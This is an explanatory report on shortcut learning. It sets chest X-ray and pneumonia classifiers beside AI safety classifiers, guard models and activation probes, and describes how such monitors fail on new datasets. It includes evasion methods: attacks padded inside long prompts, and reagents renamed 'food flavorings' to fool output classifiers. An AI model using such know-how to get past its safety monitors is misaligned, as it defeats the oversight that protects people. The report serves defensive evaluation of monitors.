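# Lessons from medical AI shortcut failures for safety classifiers and output monitors

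## Safety classifiers, clinical classifiers and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In a hospital, the input may be a chest X-ray and the categories "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". At a company that runs an AI chat system, a safety classifier labels a user's request or the system's reply as "harmful" or "acceptable". Developers use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests, cut off dangerous answers and grade new models before release. Both clinical and safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and both can learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is supposed to detect, and it may stop predicting the label elsewhere. Clinical researchers found years ago that a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital, the scanner or a sign of treatment while hardly recognising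 the disease. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found the same kind of error in some safety classifiers.

### From examples to alarms

A classifier is trained on inputs labeled 1 for positive (disease present, content harmful) or 0 for negative. It gives each input a score p between 0 and 1. The usual penalty is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so a confident wrong score gets a large penalty and a confident right one almost none. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal weights to lower the average penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the scores and labels, the classifier can learn any pattern that lowers it, whether or not the pattern involves pneumonia or harm.

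The labels are also judgments, and they can be wrong. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a freely available safety classifier, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) reviewed 3,107 apparent errors on public test sets and traced 19.4% of them to incorrect labels.

A classifier raises an alarm when its score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Clinical researchers tend to start from the share of true cases they want to catch, while safety researchers tend to start from the rate of false alarms they will accept. For a simulated screening task, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, set the threshold to catch 95% of true cases and accepted the false alarms that followed. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional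 Classifiers++*, set thresholds so that one classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. Most chats are innocent, so even a small false alarm rate annoys many people.

Two rates describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that it flags by mistake. The error rates that Lenin and colleagues give for HaloGuard 2.0 on one public test, 446 AI responses to risky-sounding questions, work out to these counts:

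| | Harmful responses | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 20 |
| Passed | 5 | 348 |
| Total | 78 | 368 |

Sensitivity is 73/78, or 94%, and the false positive rate is 20/368, or 5.4%. (The share of alarms that are correct, 73 of 93, is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common harm is.) These figures depend on the test set as well as the classifier. On another public set of 1,689 responses, the same model with the same thresholds had a similar false positive rate of 4.9% but a sensitivity of only 70%. Both results probably overstate its performance somewhat, since Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on these benchmarks and used errors on them to guide further training.

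AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful response scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with an excellent AUC may still perform badly in deployment if its threshold is wrong for the traffic it receives.

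In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the announcement, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted such false positives because a single miss could help someone build a biological weapon. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting these diversions by about 85% in its own testing.

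### Guard models, activation probes and LLM judges

Safety classifiers come in three main kinds, which differ in what they read and where they stand.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that reads a written policy and a conversation, then outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with a category of harm. The guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team used base models, which lack that training, to write them. Other Qwen models then voted on the labels. This approach is sensible, but it means that harmful and harmless text may come from different writers, which matters later in this report.

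A guard can screen a model's input or its output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input guard, which screens the user's prompt before the model sees it. HaloGuard 2.0 is an output guard. It reads the prompt together with the response so far and gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), stopping the response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Screening prompts is a different task from screening responses, because a malicious prompt can get a safe response. In a corpus of 41,944 exchanges with seven models, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Most of these safe responses were harmless replies that a filter on prompts alone would have blocked.

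An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token, rather than on the text of a conversation. In the simplest version, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the products, averages over tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model for the same task. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

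The third kind is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade a piece of text. One judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) supplies a harmful request and a response, and asks for "yes" if the response gives harmful help or "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague, along with a reason. Judges usually score a model's answers in bulk during testing rather than during live conversations. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) call them the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. A judge needs no training set of its own, but bad data in its earlier training can still affect it. When Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered safety policies, the judges mostly kept to the safety boundary they had learned in earlier training, whatever the written policy said.

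Developers combine these kinds of classifier. Cunningham and colleagues run a probe over all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with a fine-tuned classifier's score. The whole system flags 0.05% of live traffic. Kramár and colleagues send a request to a prompted language model only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. Some monitors check more than the final answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's written reasoning and actions, and stop work that looks unauthorised. The term "output monitor" covers any automatic check on what an AI system produces, whether the check uses text or activations.

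### What makes a feature a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of failures in vision, language and medicine. It describes them all as shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged this way, but does no better than guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned position rather than shape.

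Write Y for the label and S for a feature with no bearing on what the classifier should detect, each taking the value 0 or 1. S helps in training when

P(Y=1 | S=1) ≠ P(Y=1 | S=0),

that is, when knowing S changes the odds on the label. Let Y=1 mean "star" and S=1 mean "top right or bottom left", and the two probabilities are 1 and 0, as far apart as they can be. S does harm when this difference shrinks or reverses in use. Scatter the shapes at random and both probabilities equal the overall share of stars, so position is worthless, yet the network still relies on it. Swap the positions and a network that went by position alone would get every picture wrong.

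The condition describes the data, and a trained model may or may not use a shortcut that its data contain. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, tests the data and the model separately. It starts from an equivalent condition, that P(Y=y | A=a) differs from P(Y=y) for some attribute A, and then edits the attribute out of the text without changing the meaning to see whether the classifier's score changes. Of ten features that predicted the label in a large set of sentence pairs, the language model BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs, relied on six.

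The formula also cannot determine which features have "no bearing" on the task. People have to judge that, and their judgement is sometimes open to dispute. The word "bomb" in a request is at least weak evidence of harm, while the word "make" is not evidence of harm at all. The Qwen Team therefore paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" in their training data, to keep the guard model from treating "make" as a warning sign.

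An ordinary internal test misses this problem because it scores the classifier on a random part of the data set aside before training. Random splitting gives both parts the same joint frequencies of S and Y, apart from sampling noise. If S agrees with the label in 95% of the examples, a classifier that uses only S will be right 95% of the time on both the training data and the held-out data. A larger held-out sample would only make that estimate more precise. If S agrees with the label in only half the cases once the classifier is in use, accuracy will drop to 50%, even though the internal test showed 95%.

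In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts, using a pool of 18 datasets, many of them wholly malicious or wholly benign. The AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets used in training, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used only for testing.

Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the unsafe responses in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 were harmful from the first token, so the guard could reduce its training loss by relying on the prompt and ignoring the answer. They then tested it on matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. It classified both answers correctly in 13.9% of the pairs, whereas guessing at random on each answer would have got 25% right.

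### Overfitting, changed data and attacks

Internal tests are designed to detect overfitting, but they don't detect shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two by the data on which a classifier fails. An overfitted classifier has learned peculiarities of individual training examples, so it does badly on new examples even from the same distribution. A shortcut holds across that distribution, so a classifier that relies on one passes there but fails on data from a different distribution. A classifier that has learned the intended rule passes on both.

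Performance can also fall on new data when a classifier does not rely on a misleading feature. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe on short prompts, and it missed 14% of short attacks. When they placed attacks inside very long prompts padded with source code, it missed 99%. Averaging alone seems to explain this, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average over a very long prompt, even if the probe scores every token correctly. So a drop on outside data does not by itself show that a classifier uses a shortcut. The drop from 0.997 to 0.912 in Fomin's results could come partly from shortcuts and partly from other causes, and separating them takes further tests.

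A deliberate attack differs because someone chooses the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the text looked harmless to a classifier that read only the output. Such an attack doesn't depend on an accidental pattern in the training data, because the attackers hide the evidence themselves. But an attacker who discovers a shortcut will use it, and an error that might occur once in a thousand cases of ordinary traffic can then occur on every attempt.

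### Matching the medical and AI terms

The medical shortcuts have fairly close counterparts in AI safety. Zech and colleagues' networks could recognise the hospital from the X-ray, and the source datasets in Fomin's work correspond to the hospitals. Scanners leave marks on images much as language models leave habits of style in text, and Lenin and colleagues came to require that the same generator write both answers in a matched pair so that style would not reveal the label. Refusals correspond to signs of treatment, such as a chest drain in an X-ray. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts in one widely used guard training set, all labelled unharmful. An apology in a response therefore suggests that harm is absent, whereas a chest drain suggests that disease is present.

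| Medicine | AI safety | How the feature comes to predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Dataset | Positives are more common in some sources than in others |
| Scanner | Text generator | Different equipment or models produced the positives and the negatives |
| Treatment | Refusal | Treatment accompanies known disease; refusal accompanies the label "acceptable" |

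## When the data source predicts the label

Researchers rarely get enough examples from one place, so they combine several sources. If one hospital records far more pneumonia than another, and the X-rays also show which hospital took them, a classifier can lower its training loss by recognising the hospital. The hospital is then a confounder, a factor linked to both an input's appearance and its label. AI developers create the same situation when they take jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) from one group of public datasets and ordinary requests from another.

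### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different recorded rates of pneumonia.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Pneumonia cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

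They trained one image-recognition network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, one on X-rays from the NIH and one on both. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. They used Indiana's X-rays only as an external test set. The table gives each network's AUC on each test set.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
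| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about as well as the networks trained at each hospital separately. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, no worse than at either training hospital. The combined score is therefore the unusual one, and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that the network lost skill at Indiana.

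The Indiana set also has only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.931, but the intervals for the three networks at Indiana overlap too heavily to rank the networks on those figures.

### How far the hospital alone will go

After outside reviewers commented on the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a deliberately trivial model that did not use the X-ray and ranked each case by its hospital's average pneumonia rate. Its AUC can be calculated by hand from the table of cases.

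Every Mount Sinai image gets the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. The two hospitals together have 15,868 positives, of which 14,515 are on the high side, a share of a = 0.915. They have 138,648 negatives, of which 27,881 are on the high side, which leaves a share of b = 0.799 on the low side. A random positive outscores a random negative when the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, which happens with probability ab. When both come from the same hospital they tie, and a tie counts as half. So

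AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 = (0.915 + 0.799)/2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test set. The small difference is probably because pneumonia was slightly more common among the Mount Sinai test images. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply a rate of about 36% in those images.

The same reasoning explains how one network can have an AUC of 0.931 on two hospitals together and a much lower one on each hospital alone. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in this pool, and NIH supplied 79.9% of the images without pneumonia. So 73% of the positive–negative pairs (0.915 × 0.799) match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it, and only about a quarter come from a single hospital. For the AUC to reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% or more of those Mount Sinai–NIH pairs correctly. It ranked 73%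 to 81% of pairs correctly within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help.

Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals was real. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Labelling also contributed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A doctor might reasonably expect more pneumonia on a ward of very sick patients, but the hospital's name doesn't help identify which of them have it, which is the classifier's purpose.

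### Varying only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues ran an experiment because a high pooled score does not prove that the network recognised hospitals. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the pneumonia rate at 5% overall and equal between men and women. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
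|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence is equal across the hospitals, internal and external results agree. As the difference in prevalence grows in either direction, the internal AUC rises and the Indiana AUC falls. The number of cases and the mix of hospitals stayed the same, so the difference in prevalence must have produced the extra internal performance. This is better evidence than any comparison of two finished models because the researchers varied the suspected cause themselves.

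The fall at Indiana is less certain. With 39 cases, the confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest result and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. These intervals overlap, so it is unclear how much harm the shortcut did there.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for harm in far more cases in *When More is Less*. They took four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels, trained a network on one hospital's images, then added a second hospital's images and tested on both. They split patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though some of the test images came from that hospital.

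### Recognising the source and using it

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise which hospital an example came from. Researchers test this with a source classifier, a model trained to predict each example's source instead of its medical label, and compare its accuracy with chance. The idea predates its use in medicine. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) traces it to "Name That Dataset", a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a model predicted which public collection of photographs an image belonged to.

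The source classifier that Zech and colleagues trained was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). Nor did it depend on one telltale mark. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, 36 of the regions on average were enough, each by itself, to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Compton and colleagues went further and cropped each X-ray to a patch of eight by eight pixels at its centre. Their network still named the right one of four hospitals 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. (A later section deals with the marks that scanners leave.)

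Using data from only one hospital may not remove the problem. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia rates also differed between the two, at 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Text can also reveal its source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of three collections of chatbot conversations a conversation came from. Using only the users' words, with known markers of the dataset removed, the classifier was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When it could also see the chatbot's replies, which are what output monitors read, it was right 94.2% of the time.

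A source classifier measures only how well the source can be predicted from the input. A disease classifier trained on the same images might ignore the hospital entirely, and even perfect recognition of the hospital will not help it if disease prevalence is the same at every hospital. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model can hardly exploit a source it cannot recognise. However, a stronger source classifier might have succeeded where a weak one failed.

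Compton and colleagues therefore looked for signs that networks were using the hospital to predict disease. Suppose disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A network that relies on the hospital will do better on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. Learning more about the disease itself should not worsen results for any of these four groups. Of the 47 comparisons in which adding data hurt performance, 37 showed this pattern of gains and losses. The other ten need another explanation, such as different labelling rules, and even the 37 are only circumstantial evidence that any particular network relied on the hospital.

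The obvious fix is to equalise the disease rate across hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did in the middle row of their experiment. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the rates matched. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 balanced pools beat training on a single hospital. It made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded data.

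### Sources that supply only one class

A more basic limit of balancing is that it requires each source to have both positive and negative examples, and many sources don't. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) deliberately created this situation using microscope slides of two types of lung cancer from several medical centres. They first trained a network without slides from one centre, Asterand, and tested it on Asterand's slides. Then they added Asterand's slides of only one cancer to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the test. Their worked example and tables appear to swap the names of the two cancers, so they are labelled A and B here.

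| Asterand slides in training | Errors on cancer A | Errors on cancer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 256 | 149 of 257 |
| Cancer B only | 198 of 256 | 2 of 257 |

After the addition, the network had trained on more Asterand slides than before, but it misread four times as many of Asterand's cancer A slides. Every Asterand slide in the training data showed cancer B, and the network apparently learned to label slides from Asterand as cancer B.

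Kheiri and colleagues score the shift by subtracting the change in error rate on the included class from the rise on the missing class. Here that gives 0.58 − (−0.57) = 1.15, on a scale from −2 to 2. Across ten arrangements of centres and classes, the average score over three kinds of network ranged from 0.28 to 0.86. About half of the 1.15 comes from the network getting better at cancer B, which would have happened with any useful slides from Asterand, even without a shortcut. The rise from 48 errors to 198 is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the score.

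The same gap can occur by accident. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, examined a public collection of voice recordings in which all 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison had the disease. The patients were also older than the healthy volunteers. A network that used the recordings reached an AUC of 0.843, while a simple formula that used only age and sex reached 0.875. Among people aged 60 to 80, the network scored 0.787, and it scored 0.726 when the researchers also left out the Canadians. So the recordings did contain some sign of Parkinson's disease, but much less than the first figure suggested. The formula based on age and sex serves the same purpose as Zech and colleagues' hospital-only model and takes almost no compute.

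Safety datasets have this flaw because of how they are built. One team writes or collects harmful prompts, another collects ordinary requests to train a helpful assistant, and someone who needs both combines them. For example, *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, introduces a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. The collection records each prompt's source, which researchers need to check for this flaw.

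In the simplest case, all the benign examples come from one dataset and all the malicious examples from another, so the source fully predicts the label. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained activation probes this way, following earlier work. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. One probe, built on the model Llama-3.1-70B, scored 99.4% on this test. When tested on other datasets, it correctly passed 94.6% of the prompts in a new benign set, but caught only 0.5% of the harmful requests in one new malicious set and 0.4% in another. It classified nearly every prompt from the new datasets as benign, which is how a probe would behave if it had learned to recognise its one malicious dataset.

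The choice of benign examples matters just as much, because easy ones can make almost any detector look good. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that tracks how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. The paper reports that the detector separated harmful from safe prompts less well when the safe ones touched on sensitive subjects than when they were routine requests.

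### Prompts from eighteen datasets

Fomin studied this problem in a much larger pool of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material that a model is asked to process. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions and company emails. For testing, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a much larger one built on the same password game, which left 17 datasets. Six of these contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign prompts, and six contained both.

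Fomin lists counts for each dataset, so we can repeat the hospital-only calculation. Ranking every prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, without reading the prompt itself, gives an AUC of about 0.97. This is higher than the 0.86 for the hospitals because nearly half of the malicious prompts come from wholly malicious datasets, and nearly three-quarters of the benign prompts come from wholly benign ones. An internal AUC on this pool should therefore be compared with 0.97 rather than the usual 0.5.

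Fomin's main classifier was a probe that took a weighted sum of Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the pooled data takes a turn as the test set. In a leave-one-source-out test, where each dataset takes a turn instead, the AUC over all the scores was 0.912. On three other models from two more families, the cross-validation AUC was again above 0.99, while the leave-one-source-out AUC ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. Fomin reports gaps between the two AUCs of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models.

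Six of the datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
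| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The largest drop is in a dataset split evenly between malicious and benign prompts. A guess based only on recognising that dataset would be right half the time, so source recognition cannot fully explain the drop. The probe must also have learned a difference between this dataset's malicious and benign prompts that it did not learn from the other datasets. Perhaps the team behind the dataset wrote its attacks in a distinctive way or had an unusual idea of "malicious". When Fomin kept only the mixed datasets, and dropped one that was 95% malicious, the weighted gap was still 12.5 points.

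Results on the left-out datasets also varied widely. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of one set of direct harmful requests and 42.8% of another. It caught 98.9% of a set of injections delivered through software tools, while the probe on the smallest model caught none of them. A single average for "unseen data" would be a poor guide to how well such a monitor will work for a buyer.

The AUC of 0.912 compares scores from different probes as if they were on the same scale, which they may not be. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, trained on a slightly different pool, and Fomin found that the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. Part of the lost AUC may therefore come from a shift in the scores, and the ranking within each dataset may have worsened less than the overall AUC did. The same objection applies to the drops in accuracy, which use a fixed threshold of 0.5.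 The shift would still be a problem for a company that used one threshold for all its traffic.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the probe

The activations made it easy to tell which dataset an input came from. Fomin's source classifier chose correctly among 18 datasets 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, against 5.6% by chance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once and each ideally standing for one concept.

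To find which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained a probe on these features and compared its weights with and without each dataset. Let w_j be the weight on feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) the weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j,

the smallest fraction of its weight that survives the loss of any one dataset. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, about 1.9 when most of the datasets are left out, and 0.06 when one particular dataset is. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. A value near 1 means that no single dataset holds the weight up, and a negative value means that the feature switched from counting as evidence of attack to counting as evidence against it, or the reverse.

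Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts by this rule, compared with 44% on the larger Gemma-3-27B. Changing the cut-off would change Llama's share considerably, to 14% at 0.3 or 56% at 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset in the pool contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that detects those attempts will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. The formula does not distinguish this feature from one that detects the dataset's formatting, although a developer would want to keep the first.

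### Seven remedies and an open cause

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe less dependent on its sources. One, adversarial training, trains a second classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from and penalises the probe for producing features that help it guess. The others remove suspect information or change how much each group of prompts counts in training. The figures show the change in the leave-one-source-out result, in percentage points.

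| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a source classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

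None of these methods comes close to closing a gap of eight points or more. Fomin's tuning was reasonable but not exhaustive, so a better version of one of them may still help. The weighting methods, though, face the obstacle that Kheiri and colleagues built into their experiment. In 11 of the 17 datasets one class is missing, and reweighting can't supply benign prompts in the style of a dataset that has none. Zech and colleagues could equalise the pneumonia rate because each of their hospitals had both sick and healthy patients.

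For the second remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions (particular combinations of activations) that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34.4 on the injections delivered through tools. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of what identifies a dataset also seems to identify an attack, as one would expect when a dataset consists of one kind of attack. The overlap is much weaker in the X-rays, where the disease appears in the lungs and the hospital can be identified from a metal marker in the corner.

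Fomin deleted all 14 of the identified shortcut features from the Llama probe, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 point. If those features had caused the gap, removing them should have noticeably raised the leave-one-source-out result. Fomin suggests that other features carry much the same information and take over. That is plausible, and it would make deletion a weak test, because the result could stay about the same whether or not the probe relies on its sources. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

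The study shows that internal tests on pooled prompt datasets greatly overstate how well these probes will do on a new dataset, whatever the cause. It also shows that labels follow the source and that a simple classifier can recognise the source, which are the conditions for a source shortcut. But new kinds of attack, conflicting definitions of "malicious" and shifted scores could also contribute to the gap, and nobody has yet measured how much each one contributes.

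In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up from the same company, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average leave-one-source-out AUC by up to about four points. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", with no meaning attached, ranked prompts about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin present this as a better probe and do not claim that it removes the gap.

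An experiment like the one Zech and colleagues ran on pneumonia would come closest to showing how much of the gap between internal and external AUC comes from the data source. The mixed prompt datasets contain both classes, so a researcher could keep the total number of malicious prompts fixed, vary how they are divided among those datasets, and test each resulting probe on a dataset outside the pool. If the internal AUC rose with the imbalance while the external AUC stayed level or fell, the data source would explain that increase in the gap.

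## Signs of treatment and refusal mistaken for the condition

Equalising disease rates across hospitals would leave another kind of shortcut in place. Doctors have often suspected a disease and acted on that suspicion before a medical image or record is made. The training data then contains signs of what the doctor did, such as a tube in an X-ray or an order for antibiotics, alongside evidence of the disease. A classifier can lower its training loss by detecting those signs. It will then do well on patients whose doctors have already acted and worse on the patients who need it most, those whose disease nobody has noticed yet.

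Safety data contain a similar sign of treatment. When a chat system refuses a dangerous request, its safety training has already dealt with the danger, and the refusal appears in the response that an output monitor checks.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained to find 14 conditions in the NIH's public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, then went through the test set and recorded which X-rays showed a drain.

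Of the pneumothorax cases, 80% had a drain. The network's AUC was a respectable 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Its alarms were right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% of the time on those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients in most danger.

The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If every comparison had used the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be the average of the other two, weighted by each group's share of the positive cases, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. Perhaps the comparisons used different healthy X-rays.

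Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, ran a tidier version of the experiment on a different collection, CheXpert. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging taught themselves to recognise drains. They labelled X-rays independently and discarded any they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains. The researchers trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on sets of 300 pneumothorax cases and 300 X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax cases with drains. The researchers repeated the test on X-rays from the NIH, using the radiologist's labels from the earlier study.

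| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images did little to close the gap between cases with and without drains, which shrank from 10.4 points to 8.0 on CheXpert and from 17.1 to 15.6 on the NIH data. This is expected, because additional X-rays from the same hospital contain the same association between drains and pneumothorax.

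The NIH column also shows how an external test can miss this kind of shortcut. A network that recognises a hospital loses its advantage at a new one, but a network that recognises chest drains can keep its advantage because doctors there use them too. If 80% of the NIH's pneumothorax cases have drains, an ordinary test there would give an AUC of about 0.78 and hide the 0.655.

A treatment shortcut can look like a bias against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that how well networks detected pneumothorax on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women. The share of patients with drains also differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the patients by whether they had a drain, the difference in detection was no longer significant.

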